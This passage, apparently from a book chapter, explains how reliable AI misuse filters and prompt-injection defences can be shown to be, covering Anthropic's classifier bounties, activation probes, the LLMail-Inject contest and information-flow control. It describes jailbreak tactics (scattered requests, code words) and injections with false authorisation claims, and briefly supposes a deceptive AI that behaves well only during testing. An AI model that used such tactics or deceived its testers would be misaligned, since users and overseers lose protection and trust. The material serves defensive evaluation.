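The rule also explains why Redwood could not tell its classifiers apart. Even with no failures in 100,033 passages, the upper bound would have been about three in 100,000, which is the rate Redwood had estimated for the first classifier, so the test could hardly have detected any improvement on that rate.

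Tests of today's language models are usually much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight public sets of harmful prompts, the largest with 2,100. A model that gave no harmful answers to those 2,100 prompts could still fail about once in 700. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on a set of 313.

The calculation assumes that people notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. Similarly, people labelling a text classifier's failures can miss an injury that the text only implies, such as by describing a darkening trouser leg.

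The tests also have to be independent. Three million passages made by rewording 3,000 stories a thousand times each might reveal little more than 3,000 tests would, and the bound for 3,000 tests is one in 1,000. Redwood accidentally created a related problem by training its generator on only the first part of an alphabetical archive, so much of its output resembled stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler agreed with Filan that the test might therefore cover only a narrow range of injuries.

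### Average and worst cases

The rule of three measures average-case reliability, which is how often a system fails on inputs drawn from a particular source. Worst-case reliability concerns whether any input can make it fail. A classifier with excellent average-case reliability can still be useless by the worst-case standard.

Suppose that one input in ten million fools a classifier. Three million random tests will probably find no failures, and the tester can correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. But an adversary who finds one of the bad inputs can send only that input, and the classifier will then fail every time. The tester's calculation is still correct, but it applies only to inputs drawn at random.

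In Redwood's experiment, the first classifier's filter let through three failures per 100,000 outputs. Someone checking random outputs would have to read about 33,000 sentences to find an injury, which would take more than 90 hours at ten seconds each. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes, because they could use the classifier's score to bring each edit closer to a failure. More random testing would have improved the estimate of the average failure rate without making that search any harder.

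Average-case reliability may be enough when the inputs do not react to the classifier. For example, a hospital can learn a lot about a sepsis alarm by testing it on a large random sample of its own patients, at least until its patient population changes. But a clean test on one population does not guarantee reliability on another. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes rules for reporting tests of AI systems, notes the same limit on its own result of zero false alarms in 20 cases. That result supports an upper bound of 14% on the false-alarm rate for cases like those sampled, but not for new kinds of cases.

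Ziegler connected the two standards to two ways a deceptive AI system could pass testing. It could behave well until something in its inputs showed that the test was over, a worst-case failure that random tests would never trigger. Or it could misbehave randomly but very rarely. If it did so once in ten million runs, a test of 100,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of catching it, while a billion runs in normal use would produce about 100 failures.

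Attacking a system is the obvious way to look for worst-case failures, but there is no equivalent of the rule of three for unsuccessful attacks, because the next attacker may be more skilled or try something different. Some failures may also be impossible to find by searching. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a model that misbehaves only when a hash of its input, a scrambled code computed from the text, begins with 80 zeros in binary. Someone who examined the model might discover that rule and still be unable to produce an input that satisfies it, since only about one in 10^24 inputs does.

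## Misuse filters on language models

Redwood's classifier kept injuries out of stories. AI companies use larger classifiers to stop chatbots from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also train the chatbots to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get past this training. A separate classifier that reads the conversation gives the company another chance to stop the answer.

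A dangerous request that gets past a misuse filter could do far more harm than a missed spam message, and the developer may never hear about it. Someone who has received instructions for making a nerve agent has no reason to report the error. Developers therefore can't rely on real misuse for labels, and any labels it did provide might come after a disaster. They rely instead on red-teaming, which means paying or asking people to attack a system to find its failures before others do.

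### One trick for every question

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, designed its filters mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting a model that reliably gets detailed, harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They argue that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs precise instructions for many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

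Suppose that making a weapon takes ten steps and a jailbreak gets a full answer for each step 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A jailbreak that works 95% of the time raises that chance to about 60%. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model, with the 60% rate per step based on their most successful tester, and offered it only as an illustration. The calculation doesn't account for an attacker who fails at one step and tries again or looks for the answer in a textbook. It also applies mainly to novices, since a trained chemist stuck on one step needs only that answer.

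### Training a filter from written rules

Sharma and colleagues start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not discuss. In their example for chemical weapons, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help acquire or purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers that fit each rule. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model generates further attacks.

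Each example gets its label from the rule that produced it, whereas Redwood's contractors had to label examples by hand. When a new threat appears, the company can add a rule and generate new training data. The rules about permitted topics matter as much as the prohibitions, because they add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data. Sharma and colleagues also added harmless questions written by contractors to reduce false alarms.

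The system has an input classifier, which scores the user's request, and an output classifier, which scores the answer as the model writes it. The output classifier updates its score after every token (a word or word fragment), and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Because this classifier has to score unfinished answers, Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict from each partial answer whether the whole would be harmful.

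### The first filters under attack

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against an early version of its misuse filter. Testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unprotected model. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the figure could plausibly be as low as 3,200. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gave, no tester got answers to more than six questions, even across all of their reports.

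This version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version had a much lower refusal rate, but the paper tested it only against automated attacks. It reduced the share of these attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The filters increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

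The 0.38% figure also applies only to a filter for chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the early version's broader rules, which also covered biological and nuclear weapons, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic. False alarms were more common on questions about chemistry, so they most affected people with a legitimate interest in the subject.

Anthropic then opened a system with chemical-weapons filters to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their four methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

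Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could respond to attacks. But a real attacker can spend far longer than a week. The demonstration is the best evidence about the first generation of filters because the attackers came from outside the company and at least one won.

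Some failures were not classification errors. One report from the earlier bounty programme looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues found a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. An attacker can exploit such a bug just as well as a statistical error.

### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words. An output classifier given only the answer may lack the information needed to decode them, just as no malware classifier could separate padded malware from a harmless installer with the same features.

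The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It checks the request first, then keeps checking as the model writes its answer. Scattered pieces often become easier to recognise once the model starts to reassemble them, and code words are easier to interpret next to the request that defined them. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing input classifier, which already worked well on whole exchanges. But it was larger than the old output classifier, and running it on every answer increased the filters' computation by 50%.

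### A cheap first stage

To reduce the computing required, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier before the stronger one. It screens every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. Its false alarms only add some computing, so it can use a low threshold.

The smaller classifier takes about a third as much compute to run as the larger one. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore uses as much compute as about 33 runs of the larger classifier, and the second stage adds ten runs, for a total of about 43 instead of 100. Newer models and better engineering reduced this further, and the whole system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, but its first stage only checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous topic such as biology.

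The final version replaces the first stage with a probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations instead of its text. The chatbot already computes these activations to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

A probe that judges unfinished answers is trained on labels that cover whole exchanges. If two exchanges share a harmless introduction and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would train the probe to score that introduction as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues gave most of the weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe was not penalized for scoring the introduction as harmless. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word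 could not stop an answer.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate, larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. On past attacks, this pair did better than two separate classifiers because the probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's. As with a second test for rare offenders, the gain depends on the two making different mistakes. The combination helps only with exchanges that the probe flags, since the others never reach the second classifier.

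### Counting serious failures

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack all four designs, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a serious failure when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Test queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
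|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The failure rates fall from row to row, but the counts are small. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries in the first two rows. If it were just as weak as the old design, it would still have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old one, they would do that well by chance less than 5% of the time. The final design had one failure in 198,000 queries, which is too little data to show that it is better than the two before it.

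These calculations treat queries as independent trials, but a tester learns from each attempt. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions before testing the last two designs, and the designs protected different Claude models.

The time testers needed to find attacks is easier to interpret. Four attacks on the old design got the model to answer all eight questions, and each took 27 hours on average to find. Testers found only one such attack on the exchange classifier, and finding it took 100 hours. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no such attack, but they did find one serious failure, which took 30 hours.

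Testers in the bounty programme found no single attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for it, so the testers' failure to find one did not mean that none existed. The same caution applies to the final system, which received about a third as many queries as the two-stage one.

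Almost all the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which recruited the testers, wrote the questions and ran the grader. The UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the filters. Cunningham and colleagues thank these groups in their paper but don't report their results separately. The paper was presented at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but reviewers can't repeat tests that depend on private models and customer traffic.

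### One refusal in 2,000

Anthropic ran the final system silently on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Compared with that version, the final system reduced false alarms by about a third at most, while using more than 96% less computation.

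The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than that. Precision may still be very low. If one exchange in a million were a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the filter caught all of them, only one refusal in 500 would be correct. That is tolerable when a false alarm deprives a user of one answer. The cost rule would justify many more refusals if a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm. For these tests, Anthropic instead chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while refusing no more than 0.1% of ordinary conversations in a public collection.

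### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a request to a chatbot can make the answer worse, whereas a malicious program still works after it has been padded. The model has to decode the request, solve the problem and encode the answer all at once. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by applying two kinds of disguise to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other.

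The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. If the model either can answer a question or picks at random, a score of 74.2% means it could answer about 66% of the questions. The disguises reduced that share to about 10% and 32%. This loss matters most to a novice, who can't tell which answers are wrong and may need ten correct ones in a row.

Cunningham and colleagues find this result only partly reassuring, because the two disguises did such different amounts of damage. If one preserves three times as much of the model's knowledge as the other, someone may well find a third that preserves nearly all of it. The constraint also depends on the model's ability, and models improve, whereas a spammer's customers do not get better at reading misspelled advertisements. A future model that loses half its knowledge under a disguise may still have more left than today's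 model has without one.

### From short inputs to long ones

A filter's inputs can also differ from its training data for reasons unrelated to attack. Chatbots can now accept documents of up to about a million tokens, but collecting and processing many examples of that length is expensive. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied probes that look for users asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, for help with cyberattacks. They tested whether probes trained on short requests would work on long ones.

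The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and harmless tokens score −1 each. If the message also contains 100 harmless tokens, the average is 4.5, so a probe that flags anything above 0 catches the attack. If the same attack is surrounded by 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is almost −1, so the probe misses it. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, but it still takes an average.

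Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, as it did in the MalSets malware detector, but it makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a misleadingly high score, a document with 900,000 of them has about a 59% chance of causing a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

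| Probe | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long inputs gave slightly better results than the selected probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs also led to designs that use the highest scores, which suggests that how scores are combined matters more than the details of any one probe.

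This is an unusually clear case of distribution shift, because the attacks had not changed. Testing only on short inputs would have missed the weakness, and an attacker could have exploited it just by attaching a lot of code.

Better probe designs helped much less against deliberately disguised attacks. When another Gemini model rewrote each attack as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, missed 21%. The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite other researchers who think that doing so may be impossible.

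The study recommends using a probe for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone, with the language model reading about 8% of inputs, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has used the findings to put probes into Gemini, but the published error rates come from test collections, not from live traffic. The probes in the study also read only the user's side of the conversation.

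Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as the rate of missed attacks. This weighting can still treat a missed attack as far worse than a false alarm, because it applies to rates, not to individual errors. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, there are about 100,000 harmless requests for each attack, so the weighting implies that a single miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a single false alarm. If attacks were ten times rarer, the ratio would be about 100,000. A developer who doesn't know how common attacks are can't work out the ratio its threshold implies.

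### Predicting a probe's errors

A probe works only with the model whose activations it reads, so each new model needs a new probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) asked whether developers could predict how well a new probe would perform. They trained probes on 20 openly available models with up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks, including spotting harmful requests inside jailbreaks. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a harmful example below a harmless one (1 minus the AUC).

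With plenty of labels, the error E fell steadily as the number of parameters in the model, N, increased:

E = A × N^(−α).

Here N is in billions, and A and α depend on the task and the model family. For one family, on the task of telling true statements from false ones, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86, so halving the error takes a model roughly 23 times as large. In the family that improved fastest, halving the error took a model only about six times as large.

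More labels reduce the error towards this floor but not below it. According to the fitted formulas, a 7-billion-parameter model in the first family has an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. Collecting a million would barely help, because the floor is also about 0.10. When Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the error on the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

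This helps a developer decide whether to pay for more labels, but it is weak evidence about how a filter will perform in use. The test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, half were harmful, and nobody was adapting attacks to the probe. The AUC also averages over all thresholds, whereas a filter that may refuse only one query in 2,000 depends on how the probe ranks the queries it scores as most suspicious, and two probes with the same AUC can rank those queries very differently.

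### What a formal guarantee covers

Neither red-teaming nor a scaling law can prove that a filter will catch every harmful request. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to get closer to proof. A typical classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Kezins and colleagues drew a box around the lists for thousands of known toxic texts, bounded by the lowest and highest values at each position in the list. They then checked whether the last layer would flag every point in the box.

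The check is easy because it only needs the score at one corner of the box, where the score is lowest. Suppose the list has two numbers, the first between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 4, and the last layer computes twice the first minus the second. The score is lowest when the first number is 1 and the second is 4, which gives 2 × 1 − 4 = −2. If the classifier flags scores above 0, the box fails the check. It would fail even if the only toxic texts were at (1, 0) and (3, 4), which both score 2, because the box also includes points that no text produced.

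Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers for toxic language, and every box they tested failed. Empty corners were one reason. Another was that some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored far below the threshold, and a box that contains a misclassified text must fail. Running the classifier on those texts would have exposed the same errors without the need for a proof.

They also fitted smooth probability distributions to the toxic examples and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. At the standard threshold, the three classifiers would flag 90%, 80% and 55%. But these are averages, and an attacker looks for the part of the distribution that the classifier misses, or for texts outside it.

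Even a box that passed would guarantee little. The proof covers only the last layer, so it does not show that a harmful text will end up inside the box. For the largest of the three classifiers, a single box drawn around 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of new toxic texts. The method also gives no guarantee for kinds of harm missing from the examples, and Kezins and colleagues list chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the missing kinds. The guarantee for monotonic malware detectors is stronger because it covers a change attackers can actually make, adding material to a program. Nobody has an equally exact description of all the ways to reword a request.

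### Looking at who is asking

A classifier that reads only text can't distinguish between two people who send the same request. This is a serious problem in computer security, where someone defending a network and someone attacking it may both ask how a particular flaw works. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions but only 0.7% of ordinary short requests. AI developers can use evidence about the account sending a request, just as email providers check where a message comes from.

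An account's history is one source of evidence. Testers of Anthropic's final system averaged about 114 queries an hour, so the 30 hours spent on the one serious failure would have meant about 3,400 queries. Cunningham and colleagues counted people as testers only if the classifiers refused more than 5% of their queries. At that rate, the attacker would have had at least 170 refusals before succeeding. An ordinary user, refused once in 2,000 queries, would need about 340,000 queries to get that many refusals.

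Anthropic notes that in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the filters to fix any weakness it found. This could stop many attackers before they succeed, much as an email provider might notice Lowd and Meek's 25,000 test messages. This monitoring works less well if the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts, or develops the attack on another company's model and uses it only once on Anthropic's.

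Another option is vetted access, in which the developer gives a less restricted model to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Suppose that among people who ask a certain question about a virus, one in a million public users means to do harm, compared with one in 100 million vetted researchers. If wrongly answering is ten million times as bad as wrongly refusing, the cost rule sets the threshold for refusal at a probability of harmful intent of about one in ten million. The developer should therefore refuse to answer the question for the public but answer it for the researchers.

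Vetting also lets the developer lower the public filter's threshold so that it blocks more, because chemists and security staff can continue their work by another route. But the vetting has to be very reliable, because one attacker who gets through it can use the less restricted model for every question and needs no jailbreak. The criminals who obtained software certificates by posing as real businesses defeated the same kind of check. An attacker could also steal a researcher's password, so the developer still has reason to keep some filters and monitoring on vetted accounts.

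## AI assistants that read email

Chatbot filters are designed to detect users who mean harm. When an AI assistant reads someone's email, the user is usually honest and the attack comes from a stranger who has written to them. The senders and the inbox are the same as for spam, but the assistant can also search files, send messages or spend money. A person who opens a fraudulent email still has to be persuaded to do something foolish, whereas an assistant may act on it within seconds, while its user is away.

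Prompt injection is text in a message, web page or file that an assistant treats as an instruction. It works because the software feeds the user's request and a stranger's email to the language model as a single run of text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. The assistant must be able to send messages to do this, so if one of those emails tells it to forward private mail to an outsider, it may do so. In 2025 Microsoft patched EchoLeak, a flaw in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that could have exposed users' data, and said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

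### Ordinary mail is full of instructions

Prompt injections contain the same kinds of requests as much ordinary office email, such as to confirm a meeting, send a file or pay a bill. Whether the assistant should comply depends on what its user wanted and whether the sender is telling the truth, and a classifier can't determine either from the email alone.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested detectors on 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in only one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a draft agreement. One version claims that company policy has already authorised the user's assistant to send acknowledgements, and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors from Meta were close to chance at telling the versions apart, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59. The researchers deliberately left out the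 stock phrases that such detectors learn to recognise, so the result shows that the detectors do poorly without those phrases, but not how often they miss typical attacks.

Whether an assistant should reply to either version also depends on what its user asked for. It should reply if the user asked it to confirm receipt of contracts, but not if the user asked only for a summary. A Llama model from Meta replied more than 97% of the time when the user had authorised it, but also about half the time when the user had not. A copy trained to resist injections did worse, replying without authorisation to 85–88% of the emails. In another test, neither model obeyed any of 4,300 injections written by people, but the trained copy reported only 55% of them as suspicious, while the original reported 90%.

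Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed rule can solve the problem. An attacker can always add a false claim that would justify the request if it were true, for example that the head of department has approved a refund. A rule that rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones. The argument shows that a filter limited to the text must make some errors, but not how many. An assistant that could look up the refund in the company's approval records would have better evidence than the email.

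### The LLMail-Inject challenge

Microsoft ran a public contest to test how well existing defences protect an email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Each submission was an email to a simulated assistant whose user had asked for a summary of recent mail or for information about a project. The attacker won if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. In one scenario, that message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

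The contest compared four defences and a combination of all of them. Spotlighting marks the text of incoming emails and tells the model not to follow instructions inside the marks. Microsoft's Prompt Shield is a text classifier of the kind companies already use. TaskTracker is a probe that compares the model's activations before and after the model reads the emails, to look for signs that its task has changed. The fourth defence is a judge, a language model prompted to flag injections.

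Participants knew which defence they faced. After each attempt, they learned how far it had got. The success rates below come from the profit-forecast scenario with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The numbers of attempts are averages over all four scenarios, and the false alarms come from a test on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success | Real emails wrongly flagged |
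|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported | not tested |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | not reported | 10.0% |

Less than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded (about 3,000 of 371,000). But in the scenario above, one team in six eventually beat all the defences combined. The rate per team matters more to a company with something worth stealing, because a determined attacker will keep trying.

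The judge's results show the same gap. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed every first-phase attack that had made the assistant use its email tool, the judge caught 99.4% of them. Yet almost a third of the teams that attacked the judge in the profit-forecast scenario got past it. Many of the replayed emails were written to beat other defences, so the replay measured the judge's average-case reliability, while the teams were searching for its worst case.

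Evading detection seemed to make the attacks weaker. The assistant tried to send a message in response to 19% of the emails that a defence flagged, but only 4% of those that no defence flagged. Some of the unflagged emails were harmless tests of the filter, which exaggerates the difference. Still, an instruction vague enough to look innocent may be too vague for the assistant to follow.

For the second phase, Microsoft strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat the full combination of defences when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but Microsoft had changed so many things at once that the results don't show which of them helped. False alarms would also make the combination hard to use in practice. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, someone who gets 50 ordinary emails a day would have five of them held back. If one email in 10,000 were an injection, the combination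 would raise about 1,000 false alarms at that rate for each attack it caught.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Many developers test a defence on a published collection of attacks that succeeded against some earlier system. A developer can tune a new defence until it blocks all of these attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence will write different ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of them, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. In the new automated tests, a program proposed attacks, scored how close each came to working, and used the best ones to write the next batch. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For spotlighting and a similar defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted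 text, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95%. Participants in a related competition also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Someone who wants the contents of one executive's mailbox could probably afford that much computing power, although a spammer could not.

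Fewer than 5% of attacks in older tests succeeded against Meta's injection-resistant model, but 32% of those from the LLMail-Inject collection did, even though nobody had written them for that model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built an email assistant against which under 1% of fixed attacks succeeded. The success rate rose to 96.7% once a program could revise the false claims in its attacks in response to failures.

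### When attackers can try again

The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks, 4.7% of which worked on a single attempt. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. Repetition probably helped less than that because attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others.

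A real attacker gets less feedback than a contestant, since a failed email usually gets no reply. But many attackers can open an account with the same assistant and practise there, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with a filter. The victim's email provider may then see only the final version, so limiting how many messages a stranger can send to one person gives little protection.

The defender's feedback is worse too, because the victim of an injection may notice nothing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which most attacks counted only if the assistant's final answer gave no sign of them. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an assistant checking for urgent mail mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would see a normal summary and have no reason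 to report an error, so the defender might get the correct label only after the deadline had passed, or never.

### Injection rates in 2026

The competition drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Gray Swan ran it with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, whose staff helped write the paper. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including some against every model. Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But the total includes beginners' failures, and a small number of skilled participants made a large share of the successful attempts.

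The table shows these results alongside figures that AI developers published in 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results on its own tests.

| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate |
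|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Muse Spark (Meta) | 15 | 16.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 15 | 20.0% |
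| OpenAI's own tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 3.77% |

Rates from different tests are not comparable. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in the competition but on 4.7% in Gray Swan's earlier test, probably because the earlier test used only strong attacks. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages do not measure the probability of a breach in real use.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the newer Claude model is clearly harder to attack. Its 0.2% attack success rate would be an excellent miss rate for a spam filter, but an attacker can send the same email to a million people. If the email worked on 0.2% of their assistants, it would cause 2,000 breaches.

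Anthropic also reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios for an assistant that uses a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with failure in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, and attackers will look for scenarios unlike those tested. The article adds that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

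Fixed tests go out of date, so Gray Swan now repeats its competition with new scenarios and models. It had held several more rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a public contest with large prizes for attacks on assistants already in commercial use.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

A developer can also reduce the harm of a missed injection by limiting what the assistant can do. Suppose that holding back a genuine email costs the user 10p of time. If the assistant can only write summaries for its user, a missed injection might cost £1 in confusion, and the cost rule sets the threshold for holding back an email at 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. If the assistant can send any file to anyone, a miss might cost £100,000, and the threshold falls to one in a million, which is too low for any existing classifier to clear ordinary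 mail.

Removing all of the assistant's powers would make it useless, so newer designs remove them only after it has read something a stranger could have written. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built one such system, FIDES, which labels every piece of text as trusted or untrusted and tracks the labels as the assistant works. For example, if the user asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague, FIDES tracks whether the summary draws on untrusted text.

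1. The system labels the user's request as trusted. The main model reads it and asks for the three emails.
2. The system labels the emails as untrusted and stores them out of the main model's sight. The model sees only a name for the stored text, such as "emails 1".
3. The main model asks a second model to summarise "emails 1". This second model reads the emails but has no tools, so an instruction in them cannot make it send anything.
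4. The system stores the summary under another name and labels it as untrusted too.
5. The main model asks to send the stored summary to the colleague. Ordinary software checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient depend only on trusted text. Both came from the user's request, so the message goes out.

If the main model opens the stored emails itself, the system treats everything the model does afterwards as untrusted and refuses any risky action. An attacker can't override this check with persuasive text, because it follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model.

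For some tasks, the main model needs information from the emails, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction. An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but could not make the assistant take a different action. In the summary task, an email could still make the second model write an empty or misleading summary, and the rules would let the assistant send it.

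### The cost in completed tasks

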